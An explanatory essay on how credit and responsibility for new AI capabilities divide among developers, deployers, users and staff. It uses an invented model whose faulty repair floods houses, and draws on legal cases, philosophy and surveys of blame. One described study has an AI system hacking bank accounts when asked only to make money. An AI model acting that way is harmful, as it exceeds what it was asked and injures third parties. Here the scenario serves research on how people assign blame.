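# Credit and responsibility: what AI developers owe for the capabilities they create

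## What do credit and responsibility mean when an AI model gains a new ability?

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training. Engineers give it large amounts of data, score its output and adjust its internal numbers until the scores improve. The company that trains a model is its developer. When a new model can do something earlier ones could not, the developer and its staff usually receive credit in the form of praise, prizes, standing or money. The same ability can also cause harm, by accident or through misuse. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much of that harm the developer is responsible for and what it must do beforehand to prevent it.

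A capability gain is a new or improved ability of this kind, and developers do not plan every such gain. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes systems built with machine learning as often "under-specified", meaning that engineers do not give them explicit instructions for reaching their goals and so can predict their output less well than that of ordinary software. Developers receive much the same praise for a useful gain whether or not they planned it. It is harder to say whether they bear the same responsibility, partly because "responsibility" has several meanings and partly because many parties handle a model.

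### One model from training to use

Calder is an invented company that trains an invented model, Osier. Calder's executives set the budget and deadline, and want a model that writes and repairs ordinary business software. The research team chooses the data, the training method and the tasks Osier is scored on. The data includes an archive of old control programs for pumps and valves, which a university department put online years ago. Nobody at Calder gives the archive much thought. By the end of training, Osier can find faults in a pump program better than most specialists.

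The researchers learn of this from an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. They plant forty faults in a pump program, and Osier finds thirty-six of them, while Calder's previous model found five. One researcher points out that intruders can often use the same faults engineers can find, and asks for three more weeks to test whether Osier could take over a pump from outside. Researchers can propose such a test, but only the executives can pay for it and delay the launch until the results are in.

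The executives also decide whether and how to release Osier. They can open it to a few customers or to everybody, and they can keep it on Calder's own computers or publish its parameters so that others can run and alter it (open weights). According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some European Commission rules require companies to explain in a report on the model why they went ahead with its release. Calder chooses to sell access over the internet.

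One buyer is Pumpwise, a twelve-person firm whose maintenance assistant for small water companies is built on Osier. A business in this position is called a deployer. Pumpwise writes Osier's standing instructions, connects it to live equipment and decides whether its repairs take effect at once or wait for a person's approval. The user is the night engineer at a town's water company, who decides what to ask for and whether to approve the result. European texts often use these words differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. Under that scheme, Pumpwise would be a system provider and the water company the deployer.

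Government acts at several points in the chain. Legislators decide in advance which tests and documents Calder must produce, regulators check and can penalise, and courts settle who pays after an accident. Some rules also apply to deployers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that deployers of systems the AI Act classes as high-risk must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) recommends that regulation treat three questions separately: who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action with it, and what proof must remain after the action. With Osier, Calder's executives control release, the night engineer authorises the repair, and the proof is whatever Pumpwise's logs happen to retain.

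Knowledge, like authority, is divided among developers, deployers and users. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that developers have privileged knowledge of their models, but that nobody can identify every risk before a model is in use. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will do with the model, but may not know about weaknesses that developers or deployers have already found. In the case of Calder and Pumpwise, Calder has never seen the town's pipes, and Pumpwise hasn't seen Calder's test results unless Calder chose to share them.

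One January night a pump fails, and the engineer asks for a repair. Osier raises a pressure limit it should have left alone, and the engineer approves the change. A water main from the 1950s bursts and floods forty houses.

### What developers receive credit for, and in what form

Osier had been good for Calder until that night. Real developers receive credit in several forms, and who ends up with it depends on the form.

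Scientific prizes go to people. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and John Jumper, a director there, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for chemistry* (2024), the model could predict the structure of almost all known proteins from their DNA sequences, which had previously required slow and costly imaging. Jumper has since left for a competitor, according to Outlook Business's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel winner John Jumper to Anthropic*. He takes his Nobel with him, while Google DeepMind keeps whatever reputation it earned for hosting the work.

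Authorship also credits individual people, but companies may negotiate over who is included. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from both companies' products. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to have him write a paper on its result, but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because it competes with his employer. That reason was commercial and unrelated to who contributed what. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work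 before its public release. It also said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Users may therefore contribute slightly to a model's new abilities without being credited as authors.

The same result shows how valuable publicity can be to a developer. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and publicise the scores. OpenAI treated mathematics' unsolved Millennium Prize problems in much the same way. It said it set out to "evaluate" the new model on all of them, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said the team had not expected it to solve any. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. The Pioneer reported that OpenAI declined to claim the money and described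 its goal as reporting on the progress of its AI. The result did bring coverage, including Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the attempt, so the coverage was probably worth more to it than the prize.

Revenue and share value go to the company and its owners. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, had about $33 billion in revenue in 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public that November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares had an offer price of $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan,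 *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Money is the largest form of credit but the least exact, because nobody can tell from a share price which ability of which model investors were paying for, or how much of the price reflected the mood of the market.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Discussions of what "responsibility" means usually start with a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of the passengers and crew. The captain gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, but insists that the winter storms were responsible. Criminal and civil courts find the captain legally responsible, and the captain is also morally responsible for many deaths. The storms can be responsible only in the sense of having caused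 something.

Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's scheme to AI and give tests for each meaning. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, frames similar distinctions as questions, including who is answerable for an event, who is liable for it, and who had a duty to act on it. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent separates six concepts of responsibility and uses them to identify common sources of disputes about it. Two people who argue over whether Calder is "responsible" for the flood may agree on every fact but be answering different questions.

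**Having caused something** is the broadest meaning. For Porter and colleagues, an actor needs only to be one of the causes, however minor. The actor's contribution must have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Osier's change to the pressure limit meets this test, as do Pumpwise's connection to live equipment, the engineer's approval and the old pipe. The university's archive also meets it if Osier would never have learned to repair pump programs without it. Yet the university department had no duty to watch over Osier and did nothing to deserve blame, and it would be strange to sue it. Osier itself is also only a cause. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that no legal system treats one as a legal person.

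**Owing a duty of care** means having to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing ever does. Suppose Calder runs the extra three weeks of tests, fixes the problems it finds, warns Pumpwise about pressure limits, and the main never bursts. Calder had a duty and met it. It has caused no harm, deserves no blame and owes nobody compensation. The holder must also be able to carry out the duty. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A researcher ordered both to clear Osier by Friday and to make sure it is safe has duties that can conflict, so the job is badly designed even if no harm follows.

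**Deserving blame** concerns past conduct. In the same framework, an event is attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be (control), and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (knowledge). To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. Suppose a Calder executive refuses the extra tests to keep the launch date, by luck no main bursts, and the executive later resigns. The executive no longer has any duty over Osier, has caused no damage, and faces no claim for compensation. The refusal still deserves criticism because a colleague had explained exactly what the tests were for. Porter and colleagues allow for such a case because they hold that people can be responsible for decisions and omissions as well as their consequences. Blame still depends partly on the other meanings of responsibility,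 since the executive caused the omission and failed to meet a duty held at the time.

**Being legally liable** means having to pay compensation or face punishment under the law. In negligence, the most common route to liability in countries with English-style common law, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind that the duty covers. Not all liability requires causation and a legal duty, although Porter and colleagues generalise from negligence and list both as necessary conditions. As *What's my role?* (2024) points out, the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. A company can also acquire liability through a merger. If a larger firm merges with Pumpwise a month after the flood, it will normally take on what Pumpwise owes to the forty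 households, even though it did not contribute to the accident, owed those households nothing at the time, and has done nothing wrong.

In real cases too, the person held liable may not be the only one who caused the harm or deserves blame. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues observe that only the driver was held criminally liable; prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators had documented engineering failures there. Several parties helped cause the death and arguably shared the blame.

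### The question about developers

When a developer receives credit for a capability gain, what duties of care does it have over the model, and for which failures does it deserve blame or bear liability? The duties concern five activities. Calder tests Osier before release. It decides who gets the model and in what form. It can monitor how customers use Osier, and correct or withdraw it. In governance, it decides who inside the company can overrule a launch, and it may try to shape government rules. It also makes public claims about what Osier can do and how safe it is. Whether the credit itself creates these duties, or merely tends to go to the companies that have them, is a separate question.

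At least three answers are possible. The first is that the developer is fully responsible. Calder created the ability, so it is responsible for the flood, whatever responsibility Pumpwise and the engineer also bear. The second is that the developer is responsible only for what it could control and foresee. Calder would then be responsible for the test its executives refused, if that test would have exposed the danger, but not for a corroded pipe it could not have known about. The third is that responsibility passes to whoever puts the model to use. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a position close to this when it told NTIA that regulators should focus on operators, because operators make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA itself concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, according to their roles.

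Experts tend to hold developers responsible, at least in one of the four meanings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on who is responsible for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, while users were rated at most moderately responsible. Governments and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on most risks, so the experts apparently did not think that more responsibility for one party meant less for another. The survey asked about duties to reduce risk, so a respondent who gave developers a 5 could still think that the night engineer deserves the blame for a particular flood, or that the water company should pay for it.

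The answer can also differ across the five activities. Someone could consistently hold Calder fully responsible for what it tells the public about Osier, responsible for testing only as far as it could foresee the danger, and hardly responsible for Pumpwise's choice to connect Osier to a live pump.

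## Does credit for a capability bring duties with it?

Calder collected the praise and the revenue for Osier, and it probably owed the town some care as well, though not necessarily because of the praise. There are three main arguments that credit brings duties with it. The shared-grounds argument starts from what a developer must know and control to deserve credit. The benefit-and-burden argument starts from the unfairness of keeping a risky activity's profits while leaving its losses to others. The conditional-recognition argument starts from the right of institutions to attach duties to the recognition they give.

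### Shared grounds

The shared-grounds argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer deserves credit for a capability only if it knew what it was doing and controlled the result.
2. Anyone who knows about and controls a source of danger to others has a duty of care over it.
3. So a developer that deserves credit for a dangerous capability has a duty of care over it.

The idea is appealing largely because it requires developers to be consistent. If Calder credits its researchers' skill at the launch, it can't easily claim after the flood that nobody can predict what training will produce.

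People often receive credit for luck, which is a problem for premise 1. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) describes how larger language models turned out to translate, summarise and compose text without specific instruction in those tasks. Calder didn't set out to build a model that specialised in pumps either. A defender can reply that the premise concerns credit a developer deserves, and that Calder deserves less of it for a lucky skill. This saves the premise, but it lets a developer reduce its duties by pointing out how little it understood. A better reply is that by the launch, Calder knows about the skill from its evaluation and still controls who gets the model. That is enough for a duty of care however the skill arose, but this argument does not rely on credit.

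Premise 2 is too strong. A passer-by may notice that a stranger's wall is about to fall, and be able to prop it up, without having the duty that the wall's builder has. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists control over an outcome and a duty regarding that outcome as separate conditions of responsibility. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, also treat the duty as separate from having caused the result. So the duty must come from something other than knowledge and control, most naturally the general duty not to expose other people to unreasonable danger. Calder is like the builder because it made the dangerous thing, and its knowledge and control determine how much the general duty requires of it. Limiting the premise to those who create or spread a danger avoids this problem.

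According to a psychological theory called the Path Model of Blame, people who judge an unintended harm consider whether someone caused it, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to prevent it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm involving generative AI. In the study, these factors reliably predicted the relative fault jurors assigned to the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. This is evidence of how people assign fault, but they may be assigning it badly.

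Even with both premises repaired, the knowledge and control that earn credit may not be the kind that matter for safety. Calder's researchers control training but not release. Calder as a whole knows how good Osier is with pump programs but has never seen the town's pipes. The best answer is to limit each duty to what the person knows and controls. A researcher who can test and warn has a duty to do both, and the one who asked for three more weeks did so. The executives could grant the three weeks, so they have a duty to take the request seriously. (The next section covers how responsibility divides inside a company.) This duty is narrower than the one in the conclusion above, but it is much easier to defend.

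### The credit–blame asymmetry

According to the shared-grounds argument, credit and responsibility for harm depend on the same conditions. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) deny this in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. On the traditional view they adopt, a person deserves credit for a good result only by putting in effort, showing talent or making a sacrifice, while recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT has shown little skill and deserves little credit. But someone who carelessly publishes a harmful error from the same chatbot can deserve full blame, even if they put little work into the text. Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore expect "achievement gaps", in which AI helps to produce many useful things for which no human worker can claim credit, while the people using it remain open to blame.

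Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public thinks this way. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences between average ratings, with "n.s." where a difference was not statistically significant.

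| Country | Credit: standard model vs no AI | Credit: personalised vs standard model | Blame: standard model vs no AI | Blame: personalised vs standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 (n.s.) |
| United States | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) |
| China | −11.8 | +5.1 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6 | no data | +3.7 (n.s.) |

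Participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for using no AI in all three countries where the comparison was possible (a programming error spoiled the no-AI groups in Singapore). Using a standard model did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more for having used AI. Personalisation had a significant effect on blame only in China, and that effect disappeared once Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. Participants in every country gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one, but this may not show an asymmetry, because credit and blame were on separate scales and Earp and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The experiment also used only one story, about a careless blogger. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*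 later reported that personalisation also raises credit for paintings, in two studies with 774 British participants.

An older experiment that didn't involve AI found a similar imbalance. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. The chairman knows it will affect the environment, but cares only about profit. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Across this and a second story with the same structure, participants gave the main character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

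Calder's executives resemble the chairman. They wanted an assistant for business software, and they knew before the launch that it could also find weaknesses in pumps. If people judge them as they judged the chairman, the executives will get much blame for harm they foresaw but did not want, and little praise for side benefits. In practice, developers seem to get more praise than that for abilities they did not plan, perhaps because they say they care about the benefits, whereas the chairman said he did not.

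Susan Wolf's *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) defends an asymmetry in the other direction, in which blame requires more freedom than credit does. On Wolf's view, someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible for it, and can deserve praise, even if they could not have done anything else. A person too honest to lie still deserves praise for honesty. Someone who does wrong is responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, so a person who truly cannot stop stealing does not deserve blame for theft. This is compatible with the asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, which concerns how much effort credit and blame require.

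Wolf's condition bears on the common excuse that competition left a developer no choice. Calder's executives could have waited three weeks. They would have lost money and perhaps some customers, but they still had the choice. Wolf's later book, *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), describes the freedom worth having as independence from forces that keep people from choosing with a sufficient appreciation of the world. Competition might be such a force if it kept the executives from learning the facts, but they turned down a researcher's offer to find them out.

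### From users to developers

Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote about people who use AI. Their brief advice to developers is to stress that outputs may be inaccurate, put disclaimers on doubtful text and improve content moderation. Several things change when the person or company made the model.

Robin deserves less credit because the model did the work, but that reason mostly doesn't apply to Calder's researchers, who made the model. They deserve credit for Osier as a whole because of the effort and talent they put into it. Their claim to its skill with pumps is weaker, since much of that came from an archive the university put online. Participants in the Robin experiment gave Robin more credit when the model had learned from Robin's own writing. By the same reasoning, the university department deserves some credit for what Osier learned from its archive. But the department has no duty to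 watch over Osier, so some contributors can deserve credit for a capability without having a duty to watch over it.

The standard for blame stays the same, but what counts as carelessness changes. Robin could have read the post, but Calder can't read everything Osier will write, so its carelessness would lie in how it tests, instructs and releases the model. For the same reason, a disclaimer does less for a developer than Porsdam Mann and colleagues' advice might suggest. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that ChatGPT's short warning to check important information makes users responsible for verifying it, even though the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it. Warning users is part of taking care, but it can't replace the work that only the developer can do.

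If it takes less effort and talent to deserve blame than to deserve credit, a developer can't defend itself against blame by saying that it deserved no credit. A critic also can't assume that a developer that deserves credit must deserve blame, because talent isn't evidence of carelessness.

In one study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 159 British and American participants read that an AI system had hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the other, the user only asked the system to make money, and the developer had not run the tests. Participants rated the developer similarly on causality and blame in both versions. When the user ordered the hacking, they blamed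 the user more than the developer but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the harm.

Carro and Lagnado's participants did not seem to judge the developer more leniently for skipping a test than for ignoring its results. The comparison is imperfect because the user's behaviour changed along with the developer's. Neither version had a developer that tested properly and acted on the results, so the study can't show how far good testing reduces blame. Still, participants evidently did not treat ignorance as an excuse when the developer could have found out. The shared-grounds argument, which bases a developer's duty on its knowledge, therefore has to count what the developer could reasonably have learned as well as what it knew.

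### Benefit and burden

Suppose Calder did run every reasonable test, and the main burst anyway. The shared-grounds argument would then give the forty households no complaint against it. The benefit-and-burden argument might:

1. A developer seeks to profit from putting a capability to use.
2. Putting it to use exposes other people to risk.
3. Whoever seeks to profit from an activity should bear the losses that typically come with it.
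4. So the developer should bear the losses that typically come with the capability.

In law, the corresponding theory is called enterprise liability, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bazley v. Curry* (1999) is a well-known application of it. The Children's Foundation, a non-profit, ran two homes for emotionally troubled children in British Columbia. It hired Curry after making checks and being told he was suitable. Curry was a paedophile who abused children in the Foundation's care, and he was later convicted on nineteen counts. One victim, Bazley, sued the Foundation, and the Court held it liable for the abuse without finding that it had been careless.

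The Supreme Court of Canada gave two main reasons for holding employers liable, fair compensation and deterrence. An employer's enterprise brings certain risks into the community, and when these cause injury despite reasonable precautions, it is fair for whoever created the enterprise to bear the loss. The judgment quotes a textbook by Prosser and Keeton, which describes such losses as "a required cost of doing business" for an employer that has "sought to profit" from the enterprise. Liability may also lead employers to take precautions that negligence law does not require.

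The Court also limited this liability to cases where the enterprise materially increases the risk of the wrong. Giving someone a "mere opportunity" to commit it is not enough. For example, an employer does not have to pay when a security guard commits arson for amusement. Without this limit, the Court said, an employer would become an "involuntary insurer". The limit applies fairly well to Osier. Calder sells software repair, so a bad repair is a typical risk of its business. If a customer used Osier to draft a threatening letter to a neighbour, Calder would have supplied little more than the opportunity.

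The obvious objection to premise 1 is that a developer may make no profit. Calder might lose money on Osier for years, or give it away. Prosser and Keeton's wording covers a business that seeks a profit and fails to make one, but not a developer that never wanted one. *Bazley* covers that developer too. The Foundation argued that it did necessary work without profit, often relied on volunteers, and might have to close if it had to pay for its staff's crimes. The Court expressed sympathy but refused an exemption. It held that the loss should fall on the party that "introduced the risk and had the better opportunity to control it". It also rejected the idea that victims should go without a remedy so that others could benefit from the organisation's good work. A developer that points to the medical discoveries its models make possible offers much the same defence.

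This supports the conclusion but undermines the argument from profit, because if an organisation that made no profit owes as much as one that did, profit did not create the obligation. The Court's reasoning rests more on who created the risk and who could control it. Profit is still relevant to who can best afford to pay, since a company with revenue can spread losses through its prices and insurance.

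Premise 2 needs a comparison. Osier may prevent more floods than it causes, in which case Calder has lowered the overall risk for towns. But Calder hasn't lowered the risk for everyone, and the forty households did not agree to be the exceptions. A lower total risk is a good reason to allow the activity, but it doesn't settle who should pay when something goes wrong.

Premise 3 faces two objections. The first is that plenty of others benefit too. Pumpwise earns fees, the water company saves on specialists, and even the flooded households may have had slightly lower bills. Pumpwise and the water company should therefore carry part of the burden, but households that saved a few pounds they never bargained for hardly agreed to be flooded. The more serious objection is that *Bazley* concerned an employee, and the night engineer does not work for Calder. An employer chooses its staff, gives them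 their tasks and supervises them. Calder does none of this for the engineer, although it can set terms of use and cut off customers. So the principle applies most easily to risks that Calder built into Osier or could have reduced, and least easily to choices customers make on their own.

Even where every premise holds, the conclusion is about who should bear a loss. It does not directly give Calder a duty to prevent one. A rich developer could accept it, set aside money for claims and go on releasing untested models. The Court hoped that the threat of paying would encourage precautions, and it often will, but a duty of care asks for the precautions themselves. (Some statutes and proposals impose liability without fault on AI developers, and a later section covers them.)

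### Recognition with conditions

Medical journals have tied credit to responsibility more explicitly than almost anyone else. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes rules that many journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- making a substantial contribution to the work
- drafting it or critically reviewing it
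- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for it, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity get investigated and resolved

People who meet only some of the conditions for authorship get an acknowledgement instead. Chatbots can't be authors, because they can't be responsible for the work.

An argument about developers can copy this arrangement:

1. An institution that grants recognition may attach duties to it.
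2. Someone who accepts the recognition, knowing the terms, takes on the duties.
3. Developers accept recognition on terms of this kind.
4. So developers have the duties.

Critics of premise 1 say that authorship should only record who did the work. Their case has grown stronger as AI systems do more of the research, since a paper's main contributor may now be unable to take responsibility for it. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to answer for irreproducible data or fabricated images, partly because flawed research can harm people, for example when regulators approve a medical product based on it. If an AI system has done nearly everything, they want people to contribute more, so that someone qualifies as an author. Their reply shows why journals need someone to be accountable, but not why it must be the person who gets the credit. A journal could in principle credit one person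 and hold another to account. In practice, though, joining the two gives people who want the credit a reason to accept the duty and to check the work before they sign it.

Premise 2 depends on how freely someone accepts the terms and on what the terms cover. A young scientist who needs publications can hardly refuse a journal's terms, so the terms should at least be reasonable and relevant to the work. ICMJE's are, but they cover only the accuracy and integrity of the paper, not what others later do with its findings. If Calder's researchers published their test of Osier under these rules, they would have to answer for whether it really found thirty-six faults, but not for the flood.

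Premise 3 is the weakest. Most of the credit developers receive comes from customers, investors and the press, who attach no such terms. A company can also skip the journal and announce a result on its own website. Organisers of prizes, conferences and benchmarks could copy the medical editors, for example by refusing to list a model's score unless the developer also published its safety tests. Under this argument, though, only developers that accepted the condition would have a duty to meet it, so conditional recognition can add duties but can't be the basis of the most important ones.

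### Four test cases

Suppose first that Calder *declines the credit*. It releases Osier without publicity, enters no competitions and tells reporters that the model taught itself about pumps. Under the conditional-recognition argument, Calder owes nothing because it has accepted no credit. But its knowledge of Osier, its control over the release and the risks to the town are unchanged. It would be very odd if declining credit could remove Calder's duty of care.

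Crediting the machine may do some harm. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues) found that how humanlike people consider an AI system correlates with how they allocate responsibility to it and credit to the people involved. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that a system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Participants often moved part of the system's share to the victim or the user, in between 27% and 73% of the relevant cases, depending on the method of calculation. The experiment did not vary how companies talk about their models, so it is only a guess that a phrase like "the model taught itself" would have this effect.

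The original story is a case of *an ability gained by accident*. Calder deserves less credit for Osier's skill with pumps than for the skills it worked towards, and before the evaluation it didn't know that the skill existed. But it knew that training can produce unplanned abilities, which is a reason to look for them. After the evaluation, it has the same duty as if it had planned the skill. The benefit-and-burden argument also applies before the evaluation. *Bazley* quotes the legal scholar John Fleming, for whom the test is "foreseeability of the broad risks incident to a whole enterprise", and does not require that the employer could foresee the particular wrong. Unplanned abilities are a broad risk of training large models, so Calder could fairly bear losses from a skill it could not have predicted.

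Marl, another invented company, is an example of *the copier*. It buys access to Osier, collects thousands of its answers, trains a cheap imitation on them and publishes the imitation's parameters for anyone to download. Nobody admires Marl for this, and it makes no money from it. It still owes a great deal of care, because it decided on the release, could have tested the imitation first, and gave the ability to people whom Calder had turned away. Copying an ability that already existed doesn't reduce this duty, because Marl can't recall a downloaded file the way Calder can close a customer's account.

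The last case is *a contributor with no say*. A university mathematician publishes a new training method. Years later Calder uses it to train Osier, and the mathematician wins a prize for it. The mathematician deserves the credit on any account, having supplied both effort and talent, but had no part in the decision to release Osier and could not have stopped it. The mathematician's remaining duties are to correct errors in the paper and warn people about any danger in the method that comes to light. A prizewinner also has influence, which is a good reason to speak up if Calder behaves recklessly. But that is much less than a duty to test Osier or watch over its customers, which the mathematician could not do anyway.

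### Does credit create the duty?

Calder still has its duty when it gives up the credit but keeps its knowledge and control. The mathematician keeps the credit but has no control over Osier, and has almost no duty over it. So credit mostly doesn't create a duty of care, but it does indicate who is likely to have one, because the company praised for a model is usually the one that made it, tested it and decided to release it. Someone who looked only at credit, though, would wrongly overlook Marl and wrongly pursue the mathematician.

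Credit adds to a developer's duties in a few ways. Accepting recognition on stated terms creates an obligation, but only to meet those terms. A developer's revenue affects how much care is reasonable, since a company with billions can afford tests that a twelve-person firm can't. Publicly claiming credit can also create duties, because customers may rely on the claim.

Claiming credit for a capability is also useful evidence of what the developer understood. It would be reasonable to presume that a developer understands whatever it has taken credit for, unless it shows otherwise. If Calder had boasted in its launch announcement that Osier found thirty-six of forty faults in a pump program, it could hardly say after the flood that it had no idea anyone would use Osier on a pump.

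## Is it the company, its executives or its researchers who are responsible?

Calder's launch report for Osier names 400 contributors. Each can put the model on a CV, and sharing the credit with 399 colleagues barely reduces it. Blame for the flood is much harder to share out, because the people who contributed to it can each point to someone who contributed more. Whoever downloaded the university's archive wasn't thinking about pumps, the evaluation team only measured what Osier could do, and the executives never worked on the model.

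The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone collectively. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that punishment of individuals can fall on people who could not have prevented the harm, while holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

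In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified the problem as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the other three as attributing harm to bugs, shifting blame to a convenient target, and claiming a system's benefits while disclaiming responsibility for its harms. Calder could try to avoid accountability in any of these ways, by calling the wrong pressure limit a bug, saying that Osier made the decision, or pointing to terms of use that disclaim all damage.

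### Sorting out the 400

Thompson thinks that careful questions can establish much more about who is responsible than people expect. His criteria for moral responsibility are close to those of Porter and colleagues, who require causation, control and knowledge, so the main difficulty is deciding which excuses to accept.

A common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. This is often true in a company, where most people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses each replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Suppose Calder's five executives all voted against the three extra weeks of testing, and three votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that switching sides would have changed nothing. But without any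 two of the votes, each of the remaining three becomes necessary, so all five executives were causes of the refusal.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, if mistakes of that kind were probable. Strong incentives to finish quickly make it more likely that safety will suffer, so an executive who set a tight deadline could have expected the team to miss something. The excuse of having had no choice usually fails, like the excuse of competition, because some choice remained. In Thompson's example, regulators perhaps had to allow deep-water oil drilling, but they could still have made the companies spend more on safety.

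Describing the outcome precisely also helps to assign responsibility. The causes of the flood include 400 people and an old pipe, but only five executives refused the tests. On Thompson's criteria, most of the 400 deserve no blame. A researcher who recognised the danger and kept quiet would deserve some, and the executives who heard a clear warning and dismissed it deserve the most.

These shares may still look small beside the damage. Thompson accepts that the harm from a large disaster can exceed everything for which individuals deserve blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that such shortfalls exist in principle, mainly because of faulty method. Whichever view is right, Calder can compensate the forty flooded households in full. As Thompson points out, a government can fine an organisation whether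 or not philosophers consider it a moral agent.

Thompson's own solution is to ask who designed the organisation. At Calder, the researchers who understood the danger had no power to delay the launch, and that decision belonged to executives who had a deadline to meet. Anyone who knew about this arrangement and could have changed it shares responsibility for the result. Thompson would appoint named overseers to watch for such defects and get them fixed, so that it is clear whom to blame if they don't. The overseers need to be independent and also know the company well, which is difficult because the best knowledge tends to come from friends on the inside.

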